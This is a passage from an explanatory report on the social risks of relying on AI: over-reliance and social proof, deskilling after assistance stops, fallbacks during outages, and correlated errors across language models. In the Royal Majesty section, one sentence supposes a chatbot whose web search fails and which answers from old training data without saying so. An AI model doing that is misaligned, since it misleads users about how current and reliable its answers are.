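Here *s* is the strength of social proof, *c* is the advantage of being careful, and θ measures how consistently people pick the better option. The function σ turns the result into a share between 0 and 1. Tipping is possible only if θ × *s* is greater than 4 and *c* falls within a certain range.

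For example, if θ is 10 and *s* is 0.6, their product is 6, and the range for *c* runs from about 0.26 to 0.34. If *c* is 0.3, the share of people who accept answers unchecked settles at 7% if it starts below half and at 93% if it starts above half, even with the same people and the same AI.

In such a population, a small change could cause a lasting collapse in checking. For example, social proof might strengthen for a while and make people careless, and they might not resume checking when it weakened again. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis, and it would be a serious worry for stability.

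The full simulation shows no tipping point. Groups that started with high trust and groups that started with low trust ended up in the same place at every strength of social proof, even when Biswas made people's choices three times as decisive. Over-reliance rose smoothly, which Biswas attributes to differences between people, to chance, and to the way the advantage of being careful keeps changing as they learn. This is fairly good news because it suggests that checking would recover if the social pressure eased. But a gradual decline is also harder to notice, as Biswas points out, and an organisation might not see it until a serious error got through.

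#### What reversed the rise

Biswas tried three remedies in the same difficult setting, with social proof at 0.3. The last column shows how far people's choices fell short of the best available ones, after accounting for the effort of checking.

| Change | Over-reliance | Tasks on which people checked the AI | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 4% | 0.22 |
| People also see others check | 0.00 | 100% | 0.07 |
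| Social proof cut to 60% of its strength | 0.39 | 17% | 0.20 |
| Cost of checking cut by three-quarters | – | 12% | 0.24 |

Making checking visible worked best by far, but Biswas also tested it at by far the highest strength. Biswas set the influence of seeing others check at 1.0, more than three times that of seeing them not check. Weaker settings brought only a partial recovery. If real people noticed a colleague checking about as much as a colleague not checking, the benefit might be much smaller.

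The poor result for easier checking is surprising, given the research in which people engaged more when checking took less effort. One possible reason is that people in such experiments usually decide alone, whereas the simulated people are still influenced by others when checking gets easier. In Biswas's own sensitivity analysis, which varied many of the model's parameters, the effort of checking also affected over-reliance more than any other factor in the difficult setting. The table is therefore not enough to conclude that making checks easier does little.

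### Whether real people copy one another

Biswas's results come from a simulation and contain no human data. The simulation shows that social proof could be enough to make a population stop checking, but it assumes that seeing others accept answers unchecked makes people want to do the same. Experiments would need to test whether it does, and how strongly.

The closest evidence on checking predates chatbots. *Perceived social presence reduces fact-checking* (Jun et al., 2017) reports eight experiments with paid tasks, in which people were less likely to fact-check statements when they felt that others were present than when they felt alone. Prompting them to be vigilant just beforehand increased fact-checking. This supports the idea that people are less careful around others, but the cause may not be imitation. People might make less effort because they expect someone else to catch errors,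 or they might not want to seem distrustful.

Other research shows that people copy one another's use of AI. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) reports an online experiment in which the behaviour of both peers and supervisors influenced whether people adopted AI. It also cites Bogard and Shu (2022), who found that algorithm aversion reversed once the social norm favoured using the algorithm. But someone can copy a colleague's decision to use AI and still check every answer, so these results are only indirectly relevant to Biswas's assumption.

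*Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which participants judged whether health headlines were true. They could see earlier participants' judgments and the view of a supposed expert, and some also saw an AI's verdict. Accurate verdicts helped people, but wrong ones misled them because they couldn't tell which were wrong. Part of the AI's influence came through the earlier participants, whose judgments it had already swayed. A wrong verdict could therefore influence a person twice, first directly and then through people who seemed to have judged independently.

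However, participants gave slightly less weight to their peers when most of them agreed with the AI. They may have realised that those peers were partly repeating what it had told them. This should weaken a cascade of opinions, though the effect was small and comes from an exploratory analysis. It may do less against the cascade that Biswas describes, in which people copy the habit of not checking. An office worker might give no weight to a colleague's view of an AI answer and still stop checking such answers because nobody else in the office does. Biswas proposes testing this by varying whether participants see others check the AI's answers or accept them unchecked, then measuring how often the participants check.

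## What happens when the guidance stops?

People who lose automated guidance can face three separate problems. They may lose their rhythm and make bad decisions for a short while. They may have lost the skill to do the task alone, or never learned it. Or they may have no fallback, so even skilled people can't do the work. A short pause might help people recover their rhythm, and regular practice can maintain their skills, but only spare staff or a second system provides a fallback.

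In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described versions of all three in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process partly because they think its human operators are unreliable. They then leave the operators whatever tasks they couldn't automate, including taking over when something goes wrong. An emergency calls for more skill than usual, but the operators are out of practice because the process normally runs automatically.

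Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine lacks that feel. Physical skills also fade without use, so a formerly expert operator may overshoot the target and have to correct. Knowledge fades too, and people build it only by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had gained by running them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

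*Ironies of Automation* is mostly argument, and much of it is about physical control, which has little to do with asking a chatbot for advice. But its main points have lasted. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, which reviews case studies in three fields, concludes that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

### A ship that lost its signal

On 9 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The official accident report, the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), explains what followed. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates transport accidents in the United States.)

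Without satellite data, the GPS receiver switched to estimating the ship's position from its compass heading and speed, without accounting for wind or current. Nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect the switch, so it went on steering by the estimates while the wind and sea pushed the ship slowly off course. About 34 hours later, the ship ran aground near the island of Nantucket, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

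The receiver did give a warning, with one second of chirps and the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen. The officers all testified that they never saw the letters, although they read the ship's position from the receiver every hour and plotted it on a chart. Bainbridge had described this problem 12 years earlier, in a comment on making operators keep logs: "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

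The ship also had a working Loran-C receiver, which found the ship's position from radio stations on land. Where the ship ran aground, the receiver showed the correct position. But the second officer saw it as a backup in case the GPS failed, and as far as he knew, the GPS had not failed.

The officers relied instead on an alarm that sounded when the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. This worked as long as the GPS was using satellites. Once the GPS receiver was also estimating its position from the compass and speed, it used the same inputs as the autopilot. The two positions then agreed even when both were wrong (an error correlation close to 1), so comparing them could no longer reveal a mistake.

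In the last hours, the crew had plenty of evidence that something was wrong. Lookouts reported red lights that ships on the correct route don't normally see, and the second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing. Later he told the captain he had seen a buoy that the ship should have passed. He hadn't seen it, but the GPS showed the ship on track. When a lookout then reported blue and white water ahead, he again did nothing. A shallow-water alarm might have warned him up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but somebody had left it at its harbour setting, which effectively turned it off.

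The NTSB named over-reliance on automation as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, poor design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act. The officers still had the skill and equipment to find their position, but didn't know they needed to.

A chatbot that goes offline usually shows an error message, so its users know that the guidance has stopped. The Royal Majesty is a closer parallel for a system that loses its source of fresh information but keeps giving answers. A chatbot might do this if its web search failed and it answered from old training data without saying so. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

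### Losing the rhythm

The best evidence of a brief loss of rhythm comes from the chess experiment behind the distinction between attention signals and action signals. Poulidis and colleagues recruited about 300 players from 55 countries to play full games. The players ranged from amateurs to professionals, and 36 held official master titles. In some games, an AI tool gave action signals revealing the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it gave only attention signals at the same moments. In the rest, players had no help.

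Players who were told the best move usually chose that move well and quickly. In the moves that followed, without guidance, they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. The researchers call this the "uncharted waters" effect. Attention signals improved the immediate move less, but they also improved the moves that followed.

Both kinds of signal still led to better results than no help, so the later mistakes reduced the benefit of action signals without cancelling it. Attention signals gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of action signals, while weaker players gained less from being told only that a move mattered.

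Poulidis and colleagues think that action signals interrupted the players' train of thought and made them try less hard. One participant said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." This also fits Bainbridge's prediction that people who follow advice will react more slowly and less coherently than people who work out a sequence of actions themselves.

Another possible explanation is that an action signal may have put players in positions that were strong but hard to play. A chess engine's best move is best only if the player follows it up well. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) points out that people may fail to find the follow-up moves that such advice assumes, which can make their overall performance worse. If this explanation is right, the players struggled more because they had taken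 on a plan they didn't understand than because they had lost their rhythm.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the resulting positions to other players who had received no advice. If those players struggled just as much, the positions would be the cause. The two explanations also suggest different remedies: a moment to think for someone who has lost their rhythm, and an explanation or a simpler plan for someone who doesn't understand the plan they have.

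Neither seems very dangerous to society. The players recovered at least enough to do better overall than without help, and the advice was almost always right. The effect would matter more in work where one bad decision just after the guidance stops can't be undone, such as landing an aircraft.

### Losing the skill, or never gaining it

Loss of skill is potentially more serious because it lasts. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 participants in total. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. For the fraction problems, the chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the right answer. The researchers then removed the chatbot, without warning in the first experiment, and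 gave everyone the same three final problems.

The table shows how people did on those final problems. They could skip any problem, and nobody lost money for a wrong answer.

| Experiment | Task | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2 | Fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
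| 3 | Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment has a flaw that probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove those who couldn't do basic fractions. But people with the chatbot could pass this test without knowing how to do fractions. The researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI (26%) but only 6 of the 191 with it (3%), so the AI group kept many of its weakest members.

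The second experiment corrected this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the chatbot appeared and excluding people based on the results. The researchers also gave the group without AI a sidebar of worked solutions to those easy problems and later removed it, so that both groups lost something from the screen. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6, which is about one extra unsolved problem for every five or six people. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

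The reading experiment also tested people beforehand, though with only one question, and found a larger gap of 13 points. It was much smaller, so its estimate is less precise. Together, the three experiments are good evidence that people do somewhat worse just after losing a chatbot than if they had never had it, but how much worse is very uncertain.

How people used the chatbot seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked it for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the people who never had a chatbot. The remaining 12%, who said they had not used it, solved 89%.

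People chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, so asking for answers may not have done the damage. The groups had similar scores on the easy problems beforehand, which rules out some differences but not others. Perhaps the people who asked for answers cared less about the task. The 89% is a hint of such a difference, since ignoring a chatbot is unlikely to make people so much better at fractions than people who never had one.

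It is also doubtful that anyone in these experiments lost a skill, since adults don't forget fractions in a quarter of an hour. More likely, the people with a chatbot missed some practice that the others got, or found the work more tedious after seeing the chatbot do it in seconds. Liu and colleagues suggest something like the second explanation. Participants' pay didn't depend on getting answers right, so they could skip a dull problem without losing money.

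#### Slower, but no less accurate

A smaller experiment with logic puzzles found even less harm. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) analysed results from 124 graduates who used a set of clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone, then for 20 minutes under one of three randomly chosen conditions, then alone again. One group had no AI. The other two could give up points to have a simulated AI reveal where one object belonged, and one of these groups had to give up somewhat more points than the other.

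In the final stage, all three groups were about equally accurate. People who had been able to get cheap AI help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who'd had no AI and 87 for those who had paid the higher price. All three groups improved with practice. The number of correct objects per minute rose by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help, but even the gap between the no-AI and cheap-help groups was statistically weak.

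The people who asked for help did worse afterwards than those who didn't, but again they had chosen to ask, so asking may not have caused the difference. The share of time people spent thinking before asking modestly predicted how much they improved, while how often they asked did not. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among people who played Connect Four and Othello with a chatbot as coach. Players who thought aloud to the chatbot more tended to play better later without it (a correlation of 0.36), and those who asked directly for solutions more tended to play worse (−0.22). These correlations can't show whether the skill or the habit came first.

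Wu and colleagues also used people's performance during the middle stage to predict how they would do alone. Their predictions were too high for people who had used AI and too low for those who hadn't. An organisation that judges its staff by their results with AI may therefore overestimate how well they would cope with an outage.

#### Weeks and months of use

The 2025 paper *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* provides stronger evidence than the 15-minute experiments because its students were learning real school material over several sessions. Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help while they practised maths. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam that they took alone. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of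 the harm.

INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes a 12-week chess course that two of the same researchers and a colleague ran for over 200 students. All the students got AI tips at key moments, and a randomly chosen group could also press a button for help whenever they liked. When tested without AI, students who got only the automatic tips had improved by 64%, compared with 30% for those who also had the button. Students with the button used it more and more, from about five times per game in the first week to 11 in the last, even though they knew they were relying on it too much.

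Students with the button improved less partly because they completed 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, this would lower the 64% gain only to about 49%, so the button probably also made each game less useful. The damage came from asking for help with problems that were hard but within the student's reach. Skilled players were hurt at least as much as beginners, although very motivated students were hurt less.

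But both groups improved, and the course had no group without AI, so it can't show that AI made anyone worse at chess than they would otherwise have been. Gaessler and Piezunka's *Training with AI* (2023) used the gradual spread of chess computers, an older form of AI, to estimate their effect on players. It found that players improved by practising against the computers when human partners were scarce, although the computers were imperfect substitutes because they didn't make typically human mistakes. Those players were still choosing their own moves, and people lose that practice when a machine plays for them.

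None of these people were professionals doing a job they already knew. The most discussed evidence on such professionals is *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. Doctors there had started using AI in some examinations to highlight possible growths in the bowel. Before the AI arrived, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28% of patients. In the months afterwards, they found them in 22% of the patients they examined without AI.

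If the AI caused this fall, doctors would be missing adenomas in about six more patients out of every hundred after only a few months, which would be alarming. But the study compares two periods and has no group of doctors who never got the AI, so a change in the patients or the workload could also explain the fall. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in about 25% of patients even when they used the AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the earlier period. Unless the AI was no help at all, something else had probably changed. Liu and colleagues count the study among the correlational evidence on deskilling, and it is best to treat it as a warning that justifies a proper trial.

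### Having nothing to fall back on

A team can keep all its skills and still fail if too much work arrives at once. Suppose a helpline gets 1,000 enquiries an hour. An AI system answers 800 of them, and 20 staff answer the other 200. If the system fails for four hours, 3,200 enquiries go unanswered, and more training for the staff would hardly help. The helpline could hire more people, but that would give up much of the saving that made AI attractive.

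It could also decide which enquiries matter most. If a fifth are urgent, the 20 staff can just about answer all of those, provided they can identify them. They can't identify them if the AI also did the sorting. A simple form that asks callers whether anyone is in danger might help more in an outage than another ten staff.

An organisation's needs depend mainly on whether it can pause its work. Bainbridge recommends shutting a process down automatically if stopping it is simple and cheap. If the process can't stop, as with an aircraft in flight, its operators need time to work out what is happening. If they have only seconds, another automatic system has to take over. Bainbridge adds that nobody should build the process if no such system is possible and a failure would be unacceptable.

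A chatbot outage poses little danger in most consumer uses. Someone who wants a recipe or help with an email can wait until the evening, and someone worried about a symptom often has other sources to turn to. Outages are riskier for people who use ChatGPT to trade shares, because prices move while they wait. The danger is greatest in places such as emergency call centres and hospital wards, where delays of minutes can matter and the organisation may have rebuilt its routines around the software.

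A fallback also has to be independent of the thing it replaces. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries internet traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and Claude at the same time because both depended on it. Anyone who kept an account with one in case the other failed would have found both disrupted. The Royal Majesty's alarm had the same weakness, since two apparently separate systems shared an input. A colleague or a reference book would have been a better fallback than a second chatbot.

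Organisations can lose their independence without deciding to. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* describes how cheap cloud computing can lead to less dependable systems, because developers can buy it without going through their company's normal procedures. Staff who sign up for AI tools on their own might create the same problem, because their managers can't plan for the failure of a tool they don't know anyone is using.

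Fallbacks help people whose guidance is missing, but not those who have also lost something else, such as investors whose trading platform disappears with their money.

### From fifteen minutes to ten years

Multiplying the laboratory effects by the number of years that people will use AI would be a mistake. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the chatbot, and say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days. If it comes mostly from annoyance at having to do the work again, it might fade within hours. People who lose their AI at work also have more reason to try than people who earn a few dollars for a survey, and they may learn to work around outages.

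Other differences point the opposite way. A short experiment can't show much forgetting, because participants arrive with skills they already have. Over years of use, some of those skills would fade. People may also rely on a tool more over time, as the chess students did. And someone who trains with AI from the start may never learn to work without it, which some medical education researchers call "never-skilling".

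Never-skilling could leave an organisation unable to work without AI even if none of its staff forgot anything. Suppose that 8% of a hospital department's staff leave each year and that their replacements have only ever worked with AI. After ten years, about 43% of the original staff remain (0.92^10), and more than half the department has never done the job without AI. Nobody's performance has fallen, so tests of individual deskilling would not detect the change. This process worried Bainbridge, and it is probably the most plausible way for lost skill to endanger essential services. It is also slow enough for organisations to prevent, for example by having staff work briefly without the system in each shift or practise on a simulator, as Bainbridge suggested.

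Preventing the loss of skill has drawbacks, and some skills aren't worth keeping. Suppose people solve 90% of problems with AI, 77% if they have never had it and 71% if it has just stopped. The last two figures come from Liu and colleagues' second experiment, and the first is a guess. The AI then raises their score by 13 percentage points while it works and lowers it by 6 when it fails. If *q* is the share of the time that it is down, people are better off with it as long as 13 × (1 − *q*) is greater than 6 × *q*, which is true unless it is down more than about 68% of the time. Even if the loss of skill were five times as large, the limit would be about 30%, and people would soon stop using a service that was down that often.

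This average doesn't account for timing. The gains are spread over every working day, while the losses fall on all of a service's users in the same few hours. If a million people each made one decision during an outage, a drop of 6 percentage points in accuracy would mean 60,000 extra mistakes in those hours. Whether they caused any breakdown would depend on what the decisions were about and how many could have waited.

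A million people who follow the same wrong answer may all err in the same direction. When the answers stop, each of them has to guess, and many of their errors will cancel out. The main exception is when they all turn to the same substitute. If a health chatbot failed and even a small share of its users phoned the same advice line, they could overwhelm it, although each caller had made a sensible choice.

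## When do many people make the same mistake?

Suppose a million people follow advice that is wrong 1% of the time. If each has a separate adviser and the advisers err independently, about 10,000 people follow wrong advice on each occasion, and the number almost always falls between 9,700 and 10,300. If everyone has the same adviser, all million follow wrong advice on an average of one occasion in 100, and nobody does on the rest.

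The average number of mistakes is 10,000 either way, so the difference matters only if mistakes do more damage when they happen at the same time. Suppose hospitals, banks or roads can handle 50,000 mistakes at once. Separate advisers never exceed that limit, but a shared adviser does one time in a hundred. If the limit is 5,000, separate advisers exceed it every time and a shared one still does so only one time in a hundred, so sharing is far safer. Shared error is therefore mainly a danger to services that cope easily with the usual number of mistakes, as most essential services do.

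Independent errors can cancel out. When many people estimate the price of a house, some guess too high and others too low, and the average is usually closer to the actual price than most of the guesses. If they all took the figure from the same chatbot, averaging doesn't reduce the error.

### What a second or third source is worth

Most real cases lie somewhere in between, because people use several AI systems whose errors partly overlap. If *n* sources are equally accurate and every pair has an error correlation of *r*, averaging them is as good as averaging this many fully independent sources:

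effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With three models and a correlation of 0.77, the effective number is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2. With a correlation of 0.2, it is about 2.1. Adding models cannot raise the effective number above 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation. That limit is about 1.3 for a correlation of 0.77 and 5 for a correlation of 0.2.

The formula also applies when each person consults only one model and the population splits evenly among the three. At a correlation of 0.77, the number of people who make a mistake varies about 92% as much from one occasion to the next as it would if everyone used one model. At 0.2, it varies about 68% as much. In practice the split is very uneven, since about nine in ten American chatbot users use ChatGPT. Errors within one product may therefore matter more than similarities between products.

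Suppose someone asks one model a question and then asks another for a second opinion, and each model is wrong on 1% of questions. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.77, the second model will also be wrong on about 77% of the questions that the first gets wrong, compared with about 21% if the correlation is 0.2.

### Three models that made similar forecasts

The figure of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), in which GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events. The questions came from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events, and all had known outcomes by the end of 2025. The correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude and about 0.75 for each of the other two pairs. All three models tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen.

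Some of the questions dated from as early as 2019, so the models might have learned the answers in training. When Spiro removed 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with extreme confidence, the average correlation barely changed, at 0.78. Spiro puts the effective number of models at about 1.3, but that is the maximum for any number of models with this correlation, and the effective number for three models is 1.2.

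Part of the 0.77 correlation comes from how Spiro measured error, which was the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster misses in the same direction. If half the events happened, even two people who picked random numbers between 40% and 60% would have an error correlation of about 0.99. The result is therefore good evidence that averaging these models' forecasts gains little, but weaker evidence that the models share mistakes they could have avoided. Spiro says human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, not from the same questions.

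#### Whether people picked up the models' errors

Spiro then tested whether the models' errors had spread to people. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the test compared the Metaculus community's forecast just before the launch with its forecast from February 2023 onwards. The community had moved towards the models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.20), but it had also moved towards the truth, as expected when news comes in.

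After accounting for that, Spiro detected no influence. For every 10 percentage points of difference between the models' forecast and the community's, the community moved an extra 0.2 points towards the models. The 95% interval ran from about 0.3 points away to 0.7 points towards them.

This is weak evidence that AI had no influence. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and Spiro calculates that a reliable test would need about 500 questions. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled. Their average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models, so they had little reason to defer to AI. The site combines their forecasts using a type of median, which may not move if a minority of them copy a chatbot.

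The timing is also a problem because by February 2023 people had used ChatGPT for only about two months, and the models whose influence Spiro tried to detect did not yet exist. A forecaster could have copied the original ChatGPT's answers exactly without moving closer to GPT-4o's.

Spiro's last comparison suggests that the models' errors may have come from people. Before ChatGPT, the community and the models overestimated events in much the same subjects, especially technology (a correlation of 0.87). Afterwards the resemblance disappeared. But each correlation rests on only five subject areas, so the change could easily be due to chance. If the pattern is real, people were already making some of the same mistakes as one another before they had chatbots, and AI is more likely to reinforce people's existing mistakes than to introduce new ones.

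### Whether newer models differ more

Spiro's models are now old. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

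Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, depending on the set of items. However, the "right" answer to each item was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, which favours humans. Kohli also drew the human answers at random from the annotators' pooled responses, so one annotator's tendency to repeat a mistake across items would not show up.

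Two other papers report results between those of Spiro and Kohli. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models make rough numerical estimates, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested models that interpret images. The last two columns of the table show what the formula gives for each result.

| Source | Task | Average error correlation | What three models are worth | Ceiling for any number of models |
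|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | Forecasting events | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | Rough numerical estimates | 0.59 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| *Hidden Clones* | Questions about images (models from different families) | 0.53 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Kohli | Comparing sentences | 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

The differences probably come from the tasks and measures as much as from the models. Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors of any pair in Kohli's main test, with a correlation of 0.60. Their correlation was only 0.12 in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which scored how far models' responses deviated from a standard on 62 tasks. Two models that check each other well on one kind of question may not do so on another.

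Newer models still tend to make similar forecasts. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of 113 events and found that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities, while Grok 4 differed more. Removing Grok 4 from the best team of models lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because the other could largely replace it. These results can't go in the table because they measure similarity between forecasts rather than between errors.

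#### Giving the same wrong answer

Two models can both get a question wrong but give different answers, and people who followed them might then do different things. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), when two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the rate of matching wrong answers was 87%.

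Models can pick the same wrong answer more often than random picking would predict because some wrong answers are much more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) adjusts for this. For each pair among 38 models, including GPT-5.6, it used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. The remaining agreement was modest, at about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, and about 0.09 for the pairs whose writing differed most in its underlying patterns.

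Discounting wrong answers that every model tends to give makes sense for finding models that are unusually alike. It removes too much for assessing public safety, because those shared errors could mislead a whole population. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the estimated similarity between models can almost disappear depending on such choices, including which models and questions researchers select, so no single correlation can describe AI in general.

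#### Better models, more similar errors

Kim and colleagues also found that when models were wrong, the more accurate ones agreed with each other more often, even if different companies had built them. *Three Ceilings* (2026) builds an economic model on the assumption that progress removes errors unique to one system faster than errors that systems share.

If that is right, correlation will rise as AI improves, but shared failures may still become rarer. Two models that are each wrong on 10% of questions, with an error correlation of 0.4, are both wrong on 4.6% of questions. If each improves until it is wrong on only 2%, and the correlation doubles to 0.8, both are wrong on 1.6%. The danger is that people will check less as the models improve, and that a second model will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

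### How a better algorithm can make everyone worse off

In the discussion so far, sharing a source has changed only how errors are distributed. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that it can also lower the average quality of decisions. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Decision quality can fall even without the unexpected shock that people usually worry about, which could ruin everything at once, as in a field planted with a single crop.

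In one model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately than either firm does. The firms then hire in a random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate left on its list.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.5% of the time. Under one of the standard ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the average value of each firm's hire is as follows:

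| Who uses the algorithm | Firm A's hire | Firm B's hire |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 1.241 | 1.241 |
| Only firm A | 1.272 | 1.230 |
| Both firms | 1.233 | 1.233 |

Firm A gains by adopting the algorithm, and part of its gain is firm B's loss, because A more often takes the best candidate when it hires first. B can recover a little by adopting the algorithm too. Both firms then use the more accurate method but hire worse people than when neither used it, because whichever firm hires second no longer judges the candidates independently. If the algorithm has underrated someone good, both firms will probably miss that person.

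Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows down every driver. They prove that under certain conditions, no matter how accurate the firms are, there is a more accurate algorithm that will produce this result. They also point out that nobody may notice, because nothing visibly fails.

However, the loss is usually small. It is less than 1% in the table, about 4% in one example and about 0.2% in another. It also depends on the algorithm being only slightly better than the firms. In the example above, if the algorithm put the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time, both firms would be better off sharing it. Under other assumptions about ranking errors, sharing makes no difference or helps when the algorithm is no better than the firms.

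The result also depends on the firms competing to hire the same few people. A million patients who ask a chatbot about a rash aren't competing for anything, so one patient's accurate answer doesn't make another's worse. Financial trading is closer to the hiring case, though traders' decisions also move the price.

### The case for one accurate source

Raghavan has since co-written a largely sceptical assessment of such worries, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. In it, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that critics compare monoculture with an ideal that doesn't exist, in which separate decision-makers err independently. Human recruiters also share errors, such as tending to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with foreign accents.

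They also point out that firms can avoid a shared algorithm when independent information would serve them better. In a model where firms choose freely, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach, and usually the gap is much smaller. A factor of two would still be a large loss, but *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which studies a similar hiring market, also concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

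A shared source can combine many views. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms that chose among 1,000 candidates using imperfect estimates of each candidate's quality. The firms made the best hires when they all used the average of everyone's estimates. They did slightly worse when each used its own estimate, and clearly worse when they all relied on the same single estimate. It is unclear whether real firms could pool their judgments like this, since somebody would still have to produce the separate estimates.

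Pooling makes errors rarer, but the remaining ones still affect everyone at once. Hedden and Raghavan judge hiring systems by their average quality. That is reasonable for hiring, because a bad year for recruitment rarely stops a hospital from working, but for social stability the worst case also matters.

Suppose a million people would each be wrong 5% of the time alone, and a source they all follow is wrong 1% of the time. The source cuts the average number of mistakes from 50,000 to 10,000. If harm is proportional to the number of mistakes, the shared source does a fifth of the harm. If harm grows with the square of the number, so that twice as many mistakes do four times the damage, it does four times as much harm as people deciding alone. It would then have to be wrong less than once in 400 times to do less harm than they would. People's own errors also overlap, which makes the comparison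 more favourable to the shared source.

Requiring people to use a variety of AI systems could therefore do more harm than good if it pushed many of them towards worse ones. Even combining several models' answers can be less accurate than using the best model alone. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model gave the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority didn't always choose that answer. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a forecasting contest about new businesses, the best model also beat every combination tested.

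These comparisons overstate how well a single model would do in practice, because the researchers picked the best one after seeing the results, while users have to choose in advance. Aitchison and colleagues found that a mixture beat any single model when its members were both accurate and different, but they also picked the best mixture using the same questions they scored it on.

### Whether one system gives everyone the same answer

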